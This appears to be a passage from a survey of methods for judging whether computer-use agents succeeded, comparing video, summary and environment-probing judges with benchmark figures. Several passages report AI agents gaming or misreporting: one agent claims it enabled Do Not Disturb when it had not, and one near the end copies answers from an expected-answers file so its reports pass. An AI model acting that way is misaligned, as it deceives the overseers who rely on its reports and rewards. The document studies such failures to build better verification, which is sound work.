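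A vision model represents each of these 1280 by 720 pixel frames with 880 tokens, one for each patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels. It then merges neighbouring frames in pairs, but 100 frames still take about 44,000 tokens. Most of these tokens represent toolbars, wallpaper and other parts of the screen that don't change. Song and colleagues therefore delete tokens in two ways.

Spatial pruning removes large uniform areas within a frame. The program joins neighbouring patches whose numerical features differ by less than 0.3, then deletes any joined area of more than 40 patches. This removes plain wallpaper but keeps lines of text and rows of buttons, because they break into small areas.

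Temporal pruning removes things that haven't changed. For each position on the screen, the program keeps the first token and compares later ones with it. If the cosine similarity is above 0.9999 (1 means the features point in exactly the same direction), it drops the later token. Otherwise, it keeps the token and uses it for the next comparison. Here is what happens at one position when a menu opens and closes:

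| Frame | On the screen | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toolbar | – | kept |
| 2 | toolbar | toolbar | dropped |
| 3 | menu | toolbar | kept |
| 4 | menu | menu | dropped |
| 5 | toolbar | menu | kept |

The toolbar in frame 5 stays because it differs from the menu, even though the same toolbar appeared earlier. The judge can therefore see that the menu closed. A small edit should also survive because the threshold is very high.

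When both methods are active, a token stays only if neither deletes it. This could cause trouble at the end of the spreadsheet task, when the agent closes the program and the screen changes to an empty desktop. Temporal pruning keeps the new tokens because the screen changed, but spatial pruning may delete them because the wallpaper is uniform. A missing token can mean that part of the screen is either unchanged or blank, and the judge would have to work out which from the rest of the frame.

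Pruning could also remove brief messages. When the model merges two frames, it drops a merged token if spatial pruning removed that area from either frame. A confirmation that appears over plain wallpaper in one frame and is gone in the next could therefore be lost, though nobody has tested how often this happens.

### Training on instructions that don't match

Song and colleagues trained ExeVRM on about 53,000 runs, starting from Qwen3-VL models with four and eight billion parameters. Roughly 23,000 of the runs came from 30 agents attempting OSWorld tasks. The benchmark's scripts labeled these runs, 32% of which were successes. The other 30,000 came from AgentNet and ScaleCUA, two collections of mainly successful demonstrations.

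A judge trained only on successes would learn to mark every run as successful, so the researchers needed failures for those demonstrations. They gave GPT-5.2 part of a successful recording and asked it to write an instruction that would make sense in the same program but didn't match what happened. They also asked it to explain the mismatch and name the step where it became clear. People then checked the pairs, and every pair in an audited subset passed.

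The idea resembles the swapped instructions in AgentHorizon, but a person carried out both instructions in each AgentHorizon pair, whereas here a model wrote the second instruction after being given the recording.

### The results against general models

The test set, ExeVR-Bench, has 789 runs held out from the same collection, about half of them successful. Every model received up to 100 frames at 720p. In the table, the second-to-last column shows accuracy on the OSWorld agent runs, and the last column shows mean accuracy on the other three groups, which cover human work on Ubuntu, runs on macOS and Windows, and Android runs.

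| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, OSWorld agents | Accuracy, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVRM 8B | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.7% | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 80.3% | 83.9% | 74.7% | 85.1% | 78.7% |
| ExeVRM 4B | 80.1% | 79.2% | 82.5% | 77.8% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | 74.2% | 76.7% | 80.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 82.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 83.5% | 56.7% | 84.6% | 69.2% |
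| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 67.7% | 77.6% | 49.9% | 71.4% | 66.7% |

The small trained model beats the much larger general models overall, mainly because it accepts more successful runs. It accepts about 52 more successful runs than ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro, but also about 15 more failed ones.

All the models received video, so this lead isn't evidence that video is a better input. The untrained Qwen3-VL 8B scored 17 points lower than ExeVRM 8B, and the main difference between them is the training.

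The last two columns also show where the training helps. On the OSWorld runs, where agents made real mistakes, ExeVRM 8B tied with GPT-5.2 and did worse than Seed-2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead comes entirely from the other groups, where the failures seem to be mostly mismatched instructions that GPT-5.2 wrote, the kind of failure ExeVRM was trained on. The OSWorld comparison is also limited, since those runs cover only ten tasks.

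Song and colleagues describe a weakness that may explain part of this. Agents often fail several times before they succeed, for instance by clicking the cells around the right one in a spreadsheet. ExeVRM can judge such a run a failure because of this trial and error, even when the final result is correct. Its recall was 77.7% on the OSWorld agent runs, compared with 84% to 95% on the other groups.

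ExeVRM can also point to the part of a run where the first error happens. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and correct time ranges, divided by the total span they cover. If the error lasts from second 12 to second 16 and the model answers 10 to 14, the overlap is two seconds and the span is six, so it scores 0.33. ExeVRM scored higher than the other models tested, but it had an advantage here as well, because its training data marked the step where each mismatch became clear.

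### Does video beat a few screenshots?

The paper also compares video with older inputs by running several earlier judge designs on Qwen3-VL. The table gives accuracy for the 8B model. The fifth row, taken from the main results, is the same model given video but no special training.

| Input | Trained as a judge | Ubuntu, human runs | macOS and Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot, short action list | no | 55.0% | 68.0% |
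| First and last screenshots, actions and reasoning | no | 58.5% | 78.2% |
| All screenshots at 360p, step-by-step prompt | no | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| All screenshots at 360p, ZeroGUI prompt | no | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Video at 720p | no | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Pruned video at 720p (ExeVRM) | yes | 84.0% | 89.0% |

Song and colleagues conclude that dense video is better than sparse screenshots, but they compare the trained model in the last row with the untrained ones in the first four. The fifth row is a better match, and it supports their conclusion on Ubuntu, where video leads by more than ten points. But on macOS and Windows, the judge given two screenshots and the agent's text does better than the one given video.

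Even that comparison is doubtful, because the judges don't seem to have been scored on the same mix of successful and failed runs. For macOS and Windows, the published accuracy, precision and recall of the four older judges are consistent only if about three quarters of the runs were successes, while ExeVRM's figures imply about half. A judge that accepted every run in the older judges' mix would have had roughly 75% accuracy, which is higher than three of those four judges achieved.

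The poor results at 360p fit the dilemma. Without pruning, all the screenshots at 720p exceeded the 80 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, so the researchers shrank them to 360p. The judges that received every shrunken screenshot did worse than the one that received only the last screenshot at full size plus a list of actions, though the action list may account for some of the difference.

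### What resolution and pruning contribute

The researchers also trained versions of ExeVRM with different inputs. These tests are more informative, because every version had been trained for the task.

| Model and input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 360p | 81.5% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| 8B, 720p, both kinds of pruning | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.7% |
| 4B, 360p | 79.3% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
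| 4B, 720p, both kinds of pruning | 80.1% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| 4B, 720p, spatial pruning only | 77.6% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| 4B, 720p, temporal pruning only | 80.3% | 81.3% | 79.3% |

With the sharper input, the 8B model correctly accepted about 28 more successful runs, while the number of failures it wrongly accepted hardly changed. The smaller model's accuracy improved by less than a point, or about six runs. The 720p versions also used pruning, so the tests measure the combined effect of resolution and pruning. That is still the relevant comparison for a designer with a fixed memory limit, and pruned sharp frames did at least as well as blurry ones in both cases.

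Spatial pruning alone did worse than the blurry frames. Temporal pruning alone gave the highest accuracy for the 4B model, though it beat the combination by less than two runs. The researchers suggest that spatial pruning sometimes deletes faint but important details, while success depends mostly on what changes between frames. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why adding spatial to temporal pruning raised recall from 79.3% to 82.5%. Each version has only one published result, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

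Combining spatial and temporal pruning mainly saves memory. At 50 frames, training used about 49.5 gigabytes with both, 56 with spatial pruning alone and 68 with temporal pruning alone. The researchers measured how memory and speed changed with the number of frames, but not how accuracy changed, so their results don't show how many frames the judge needs.

Pruning doesn't remove the limit on length either. The tests cut longer runs to 100 evenly spaced frames. The median run in AgentHorizon has 121 steps, so this sampling would drop about a sixth of its screenshots before pruning began.

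### A summary updated after each step

A running summary has no such limit, because the input needed to update it stays about the same size however long the run is. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to help an agent during a run. After each action, a model receives the instruction, the previous summary, the action, and the screenshots from before and after the action. The model then writes a new summary of what the agent has achieved, for example that it opened the Downloads folder and found a subfolder empty. On web tasks of at most 15 steps, this summary alone raised the success rate of an agent using Gemini 3 Flash from 30.0% to 42.9%. This shows that the summary helps an agent plan, but not that a judge could rely on it for a verdict.

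An early mistake can persist through the summaries. Suppose the model misreads the save dialog at step 12 and writes "saved the spreadsheet in Documents" when the folder was Downloads. At step 13, it receives this sentence but no longer has the screenshot of the dialog. Every later summary builds on the error, and only a new view of the folder is likely to correct it. Omissions also persist. If the summary leaves out a warning at step 12, the judge cannot know about it at step 100.

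In the text record that *EVIDENT* uses, each screenshot has its own entry, so misreading one screen doesn't alter the other entries. The judge would see both the mistake and a later entry that contradicts it by showing the file in Downloads, whereas a running summary may already have merged the two into one statement. Keeping the original screenshots would also let a judge check them, as SeekJudge does when its text description doesn't answer a question.

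## Success that no recorded screenshot shows: judges that query the environment

Shrinking screenshots, extracting their text and pruning video all use only images the harness recorded. If the harness recorded no image of the result, none of these methods can reveal it, so the judge has to query the computer or phone directly.

### Results that leave no picture

One OSWorld task asks the agent to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. In a run from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the agent opened the notification panel, where the switch was off, and clicked it. The panel disappeared, so the next screenshot showed only the desktop, and the agent reported that it had turned the mode on. The click had not turned it on, but a successful click could have left nearly the same screenshots.

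A setting or file can also change without any window showing the change. Another agent, asked to switch Chrome's language to Korean, ran shell commands instead of opening the browser's settings. A screenshot of a terminal may show such commands, but someone has to read the settings file or restart the browser to see whether they worked.

Messages pose a similar problem. If an agent presses "Send" while the connection is down, many mail programs move the message to an outbox and close the compose window, just as they would if the message had been sent. The last screenshot looks like success, although the recipient has received nothing.

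A judge given only the record can reject a success for lack of proof, as several did in MobileJudgeBench, or accept an unsupported claim.

### ProRe: one model asks and another looks

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, divide the judging between a general model, called the reasoner, and an agent that can operate the phone, called the evaluator:

1. The reasoner reads the user's instruction, works out what should be true if the agent succeeded, and writes a short checking task. For "Take two photos", it might ask the evaluator to find newly taken photos in the gallery.
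2. Once the original agent has stopped, the evaluator carries out the checking task on the phone. It can take at most as many steps as the original run.
3. The evaluator condenses both the original run and its own findings into short claims.
4. The reasoner discards claims about things the evaluator itself caused, compares the remaining ones, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

In one run, an agent had to move the note "shy_king_copy.md" from the folder StudyGuides to MeetingMinutes. It moved the note and returned to StudyGuides, where the screen showed a different note, "final_shy_king_copy.md". The similar name misled a judge that read only the run, and it marked the run as a failure. ProRe's evaluator opened MeetingMinutes and found the note there. The check took five steps, and the task took eleven.

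Checking a task usually takes fewer steps than doing it. Dai and colleagues normally use V-Droid, an eight-billion-parameter phone agent, as the evaluator. Averaged over three phone benchmarks, it needed about 6 steps for a checking task and 13 for an original task, and it completed 66% of the checks and 42% of the tasks. Because it failed a third of the checks, the reasoner often has to decide without the evidence they were meant to collect.

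### How much probing improves the verdict

On AndroidWorld, ProRe agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 93.7% of runs, averaged over three agents. The table lists the corresponding averages for four judges that read only the record, one from *DigiRL* and the others from similar projects that train or evaluate agents.

| Judge | Given the last state | Given the full run |
|---|---|---|
| DistRL | 75.3% | 86.1% |
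| DigiRL | 78.5% | 84.6% |
| WebRL | 85.8% | 86.9% |
| Step-Critic | 86.6% | 88.4% |

(The published average in the first cell is 85.3%, but the three figures behind it average 75.3%.)

ProRe's lead over the best of these judges is 5.3 points here, but only 1.5 on AndroidLab and 3.0 on MobileAgentBench, two other phone benchmarks. On 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld, ProRe judged 92 correctly and the best older judges 88.

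These judges also differ in their prompts. An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of probing, because it starts with the reasoner alone and adds one part of the system at a time. The counts below were calculated from percentages of about 116 runs.

| Version | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 88.8% | 9 | 4 |
| Probing with a stock question | 89.5% | 3 | 9 |
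| Probing with a question written for the task | 91.4% | 2 | 8 |
| The same, with findings condensed into claims | 93.1% | 4 | 4 |
| The same, with repeated rounds of probing | 94.8% | 3 | 3 |

The whole gain from the first row to the fourth, which is the standard system, came from accepting five fewer failures. In *WebVoyager*, by contrast, earlier screenshots mainly helped the judge recognise successes. This difference makes sense if a record with all its screenshots already shows most successes, while a false claim goes unnoticed until someone checks it. But five runs are few, and another set of runs could easily give a different split.

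The middle rows show a danger of probing. With a stock question, the judge accepted far fewer failures but rejected more than twice as many successes, probably because an evaluator sometimes opens the wrong page and finds nothing, which the reasoner then treats as evidence of failure.

A weak evaluator can make the verdict less accurate than it would be without probing. When Dai and colleagues replaced V-Droid with four other evaluators in turn, accuracy fell from 93.1% to between 85.7% and 90.5%. With three of the four, the system scored below the 88.8% that the reasoner reached alone, assuming both tests used the same runs. The standard system scored 93.1% in both tests, which suggests that they did.

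ProRe costs about $0.063 per task, compared with $0.010 to $0.017 for the older judges. That covers writing the checking task ($0.013) and producing and comparing the claims ($0.050), so it apparently leaves out the cost of running V-Droid and the phone. Dai and colleagues argue that ProRe's accuracy offsets its higher cost, because a developer needs fewer runs to collect 1,000 correctly identified successes. They estimate the total at $1,748 with ProRe and $1,767 with Step-Critic. This calculation assumes that a judge's accuracy on successful runs equals its overall accuracy, which is doubtful because the ablation shows probing helping only with failures.

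### What the checking tasks leave out

The evaluator can confirm only what the reasoner's checking task covers. Dai and colleagues list original tasks with the checking task that the reasoner generated for each, and some of these checks are incomplete.

| Original task | Check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Move a note from StudyGuides to MeetingMinutes | Find the note in MeetingMinutes | The agent copied the note and left the original |
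| Delete duplicate expenses but keep one of each | Verify that the list contains no duplicates | The agent deleted every copy |
| Take one photo | Find the most recent photo in the gallery | The photo was there before the run |

The last column is an inference from the wording and does not come from the study. A better check for a different task tests whether a file is in its new folder and not in the old one.

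The record can fill some of these gaps. If it shows that the agent deleted every copy of an expense, the reasoner can reject the run whatever the list looks like now. To judge the photo task, the reasoner needs either the record or a list of the photos that existed before the run, because the final state alone doesn't show when the run began.

Deletions are also hard to confirm by looking. If the evaluator can't find an expense called "Rental Income", the agent may have deleted it, or the evaluator may have searched the wrong month. A script that reads the app's database doesn't have this problem.

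### VAGEN: the record first, then the machine

Cui and colleagues argue that ProRe relies too much on probing and too little on the run itself, since its reasoner sees the record only as condensed claims. Their own system, VAGEN, uses one agent that can inspect both the stored run and the live machine. The most expensive checks come last:

- The judge starts with the instruction, the last screenshot and a one-sentence description of each step. Another model writes these descriptions from the agent's text, keeping what the agent saw and did but dropping its plans. If the outcome is clear, the judge stops here.
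- If not, it opens earlier screenshots, choosing them with the help of the descriptions.
- If the record is still inconclusive, it queries the machine. It can run shell commands or Python code, or operate the screen as the original agent did. On phones, only the screen is available.

In the Do Not Disturb run, the judge couldn't tell from the screenshots before and after the click whether the mode was on. It took a new screenshot and noticed a notification on the desktop, which the mode should have suppressed. After opening the wrong menu, it found the notification panel, where the switch was still off. It confirmed this with several shell commands and rejected the run.

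### Accuracy on desktop runs

Cui and colleagues tested the system on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every judge. The first set of runs came from an agent that used the same model. The benchmark's scripts accepted 55.9% of these runs, and two annotators agreed that the scripts had wrongly rejected another 34 runs. In one of those 34, the script read the system state correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. The agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

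The counts in this table are approximate and follow from the published percentages, with the corrected labels as the reference.

| Judge | Evidence | Successes accepted, of 236 | Failures accepted, of 125 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | last screenshot | 172 | 29 | 73.8% |
| ZeroGUI | last 15 screenshots | 208 | 31 | 83.7% |
| FullTrajEval | last 15 screenshots and the agent's text and actions | 211 | 30 | 84.7% |
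| ProRe | record and probing | 214 | 24 | 87.3% |
| VAGEN | record, then probing if needed | 225 | 14 | 92.9% |

VAGEN accepted about 17 more successful runs and about 17 fewer failed runs than the ZeroGUI judge, which reads only screenshots. On runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent, VAGEN's accuracy was 93.4%, ProRe's 88.4% and ZeroGUI's 86.7%. The differences were smaller on AndroidWorld, where VAGEN scored 93.1% for the Claude agent, ProRe 91.4% and ZeroGUI 87.1%. VAGEN's lead over ProRe there was about two runs.

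ZeroGUI normally receives every screenshot, but here it received only the last 15 because of the context limit. VAGEN could open any screenshot, so part of its lead could come from screenshots that ZeroGUI never received.

### What access to the machine adds

Cui and colleagues also removed VAGEN's tools one group at a time. This is the best evidence in these studies on the value of querying the environment, because the model, the runs and the rest of the judge stay the same. The accuracies are lower than before because the labels come from the unrevised scripts, which even a perfect judge would disagree with on 34 of the Claude runs. The last two columns are for the Claude runs.

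| Tools | Accuracy, Claude runs | Accuracy, UI-TARS runs | Judge's steps | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.1% | 85.0% | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| No shell or Python | 82.0% | 84.5% | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| No operation of the screen | 79.4% | 80.9% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| No access to the machine | 78.5% | 79.2% | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| No stored screenshots | 80.5% | 82.2% | 21.3 | 18.4 |

Access to the machine raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 points on one set of runs and 5.8 on the other, or about 17 and 21 verdicts. It also added about 11 judging steps per Claude run. Judging a Claude run with all the tools took about 60% as many steps as the agent took to do the task, which averaged 28.5.

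Most of the gain came from operating the screen, which is surprising because a single command can often read a setting that takes several clicks to find. Without control of the screen, the judge took fewer than eight steps in total, which suggests that it seldom ran commands. With all the tools, it used about two and a half shell commands per run, perhaps often to confirm what it had just seen, as in the Do Not Disturb case. A judge more strongly encouraged to use the shell might do better without the screen than this one did.

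When Cui and colleagues removed the stored screenshots, the judge was less accurate and needed about four more steps, because it had to find out from the live machine what the screenshots would have shown.

VAGEN's verdicts were also the most useful training reward of those tested. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 22.4% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks before reinforcement learning, 34.3% after training with VAGEN as the judge, and 30.5% after training with ProRe. The paper describes one training setup and no repeated runs, so some of the 3.8-point difference could be luck.

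### Office files in AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* compares judges with and without access to the environment on three kinds of task: web research, files and databases, and office work from OSWorld. The office part has 104 runs in programs similar to PowerPoint, Word and Excel. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Access to the environment | Slides | Documents | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | no | 45.1 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
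| GPT-5-mini | yes | 76.3 | 72.2 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 58.4 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | 83.1 | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 76.1 | 72.1 | 74.3 |

Access to the environment raised GPT-5-mini's scores by 18 to 31 points and DeepSeek's by 9 to 25. With that access, GPT-5-mini matched or beat Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model that had only the record of the run.

These gains are several times those in VAGEN's ablation, but the judges without access probably had much less information than VAGEN's did. DeepSeek V3.2 can't read images, so without access it must have judged from text. The benchmark describes its records as raw action sequences, which suggests that the other models received no screenshots either. A judge can hardly tell from a list of clicks whether a heading ended up in the right colour. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a judge should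 look at the finished file, but we can learn little from it about how much that would help a judge that already has a full set of screenshots.

The office part has two runs per task. If one run in each pair is a success, a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of 66.7, higher than all of GPT-5-mini's scores from the record alone.

DeepSeek's scores rose with the number of turns it could take in the environment, most steeply at first, and extra turns helped most with slides and documents. The judge did best on documents with screenshots of the live program, but on spreadsheets it needed both screenshots and the accessibility tree. This difference is plausible because a screenshot shows only part of a spreadsheet and the accessibility tree's text omits some of a document's formatting, but it comes from only 24 document runs and 38 spreadsheet runs.

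### A judge in the agent's workspace

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues at Handshake AI Research (2026) put their judge, Gandalf, in the same environment as the agent. Their main tasks are investment-banking work, such as valuation models and presentations, and the agents work through files and tool calls rather than a screen. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about agents that use a graphical interface.

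Gandalf starts after the agent has finished. It receives a terminal, a file editor, the environment's tools and a list of criteria, and chooses which files to open and which calculations to run. It works on a temporary copy of the agent's files under a separate user account. Its tools can't change the original work or the environment's data.

Two bankers labeled 2,464 criteria on 24 tasks, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. Another 396 criteria come from an unpublished set of personal tasks, such as arranging appointments and sending messages. The table shows the share of criteria each judge got wrong.

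| Judge | Evidence | Banking | Personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | files and tools in the environment | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | changed files, converted to text | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | the record of the run, including tool outputs | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | files, read in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

AutoRubric never opens the files, yet it comes within about two points of Gandalf on both sets. The record it reads contains much more than a list of clicks. When an agent sends a message by calling a tool, the record includes the message text and the tool's reply, which may show whether the message went out, while a click on "Send" leaves only coordinates and a screenshot. So a judge that sees only the record can do well if the record includes the system's responses.

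Archipelago is nearly as good as Gandalf on banking, where the result is a set of files, but does badly on the personal tasks. Its text copy of the files apparently doesn't capture what the agent's tools did to a calendar or a messaging service. On the group of criteria that includes whether the agent sent a message, Archipelago was wrong 34.8% of the time, compared with 13.6% for Gandalf.

Dücker and colleagues also removed the environment's special tools, such as market-data lookups, while leaving the judge its terminal and the files. They found no measurable effect on banking tasks, possibly because the agent had already saved the data it looked up, so the judge could read it from the files. The test doesn't measure the value of opening the files, because every version of the judge could open them.

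Inspecting the environment can cost less than judging from the record alone. With Gemini 3 Flash, one pass over the 24 banking tasks cost $9.81 for Gandalf and $80.92 for AutoRubric, which resends the whole record for each criterion. On the personal tasks, which have far fewer criteria, Gandalf cost $7.68 and AutoRubric $1.43.

### A correct memo that scored 0.5

A judge with access to the right file can still miss some of its contents. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the data company Scale AI in which a model judge gave a score of 0.5 out of 1 to a financial memo known to be perfect. The program that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted its text and tables but dropped the charts, which were images.

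With a vision model added to read the charts, the same memo scored 0.98. The judge could then also catch a real error in another memo, by a leading model, where one bar in a chart pointed the wrong way and made a loss look like a gain. That memo's score dropped to 0.35.

The judge marked the chart items as correct without seeing the charts, while noting that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Shi and colleagues don't explain which items accounted for the lost half. They report that their judge once gave three identical copies of another output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, so a single score is a rough measurement. The rise from 0.5 to 0.98 is much larger than that variation, but crediting charts that the judge never saw is a serious fault even if the total is right.

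Scripts that open a file can also miss errors in it if they don't check the number that matters. Shi and colleagues took correct documents from 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each. None of the scripts that checked them failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by between 0.4% and 10.7%. A coding model had written these scripts, and all had passed the usual test of giving the correct document full marks.

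### When checking changes the result

A judge that operates a machine can also alter it. Opening an unread email may mark it as read, and clicking on a settings page can change the setting that the judge is checking. If the agent left a document unsaved, a judge that closes the program and presses "Save" has completed the task for the agent.

ProRe deals with this afterwards by telling the reasoner to discard any claim about the evaluator's own actions, such as an accidental save. Removing the filter for irrelevant and misleading claims lowered accuracy on AndroidWorld by 1.7 points, or about two runs. But the reasoner can discount only the changes that the evaluator noticed and reported.

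VAGEN has a read-only mode for repeated votes on the same run, because a change made during one vote would affect the next. Its prompt forbids changes and a second model checks for them, but the judge can still make one by mistake. Cui and colleagues found accuracy only slightly lower without the restriction, so harmful changes were probably rare in their tests. They still recommend a sandbox with limited permissions, since a judge that runs shell commands could delete files or expose private data.

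Gandalf's separate account and copied files give stronger protection because they work even if the judge disobeys its instructions. This setup is easy for a folder of spreadsheets but harder for a graphical program with unsaved changes in memory, and a judge can't make a private copy of someone else's website.

### When the machine is gone

All of these judges need the environment as the agent left it, which may not be available. Large collections of runs, such as the one in OSReward, are kept after their virtual machines are gone, and during training a developer may want to reuse a machine immediately for the next task.

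One remedy is to save a snapshot of each machine, but Cui and colleagues warn that snapshots take a lot of storage and load slowly. Another is to start a fresh machine and replay the agent's actions. AJ-Bench does this for its office tasks, and ProRe does it when several evaluators check the same run on different emulators. A small delay or an unexpected pop-up can send a replayed click to the wrong place, so ProRe matches recorded actions to similar elements on the new screen. AJ-Bench removed tasks with unstable screens and kept only those that ended in the same state each time, so its results come from tasks that suit replaying.

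Some actions shouldn't be replayed unless the site is a simulation, because repeating the run would, for example, send another email or buy another ticket.

The agent could also collect proof before it stops. *SmartSnap* (2025) trains a phone agent to do its task and assemble a small set of evidence for the judge. In the music-player task from MobileJudgeBench, such an agent could open the queue after adding the songs, so the judge could see the result without operating the phone. The paper reports lower judging costs and more completed tasks on AndroidLab. However, the agent controls what the judge sees, and training rewards whatever selection the judge accepts. Keeping the full record and inspecting it in a sample of accepted runs would be a sensible precaution.

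### When the state has moved on

The state of a running machine may change after the agent finishes. A message waiting in the outbox may go out when the connection returns, so a judge that checks immediately rejects the run and one that checks an hour later accepts it. A countdown may expire, a shop may cancel an order, or another user may edit a shared document. The record of the run helps because it shows the state at a known time. A designer who relies on later checks should record the time of each one and decide in advance whether the task requires a message to be sent or only submitted.

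The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. Shi and colleagues describe a task that called for two financial risk reports. The agent skipped the analysis, found the file with the expected answers, and copied them word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed. A judge that inspected only the finished files would have had no reason to reject them, because the evidence of copying was in the record of the run.
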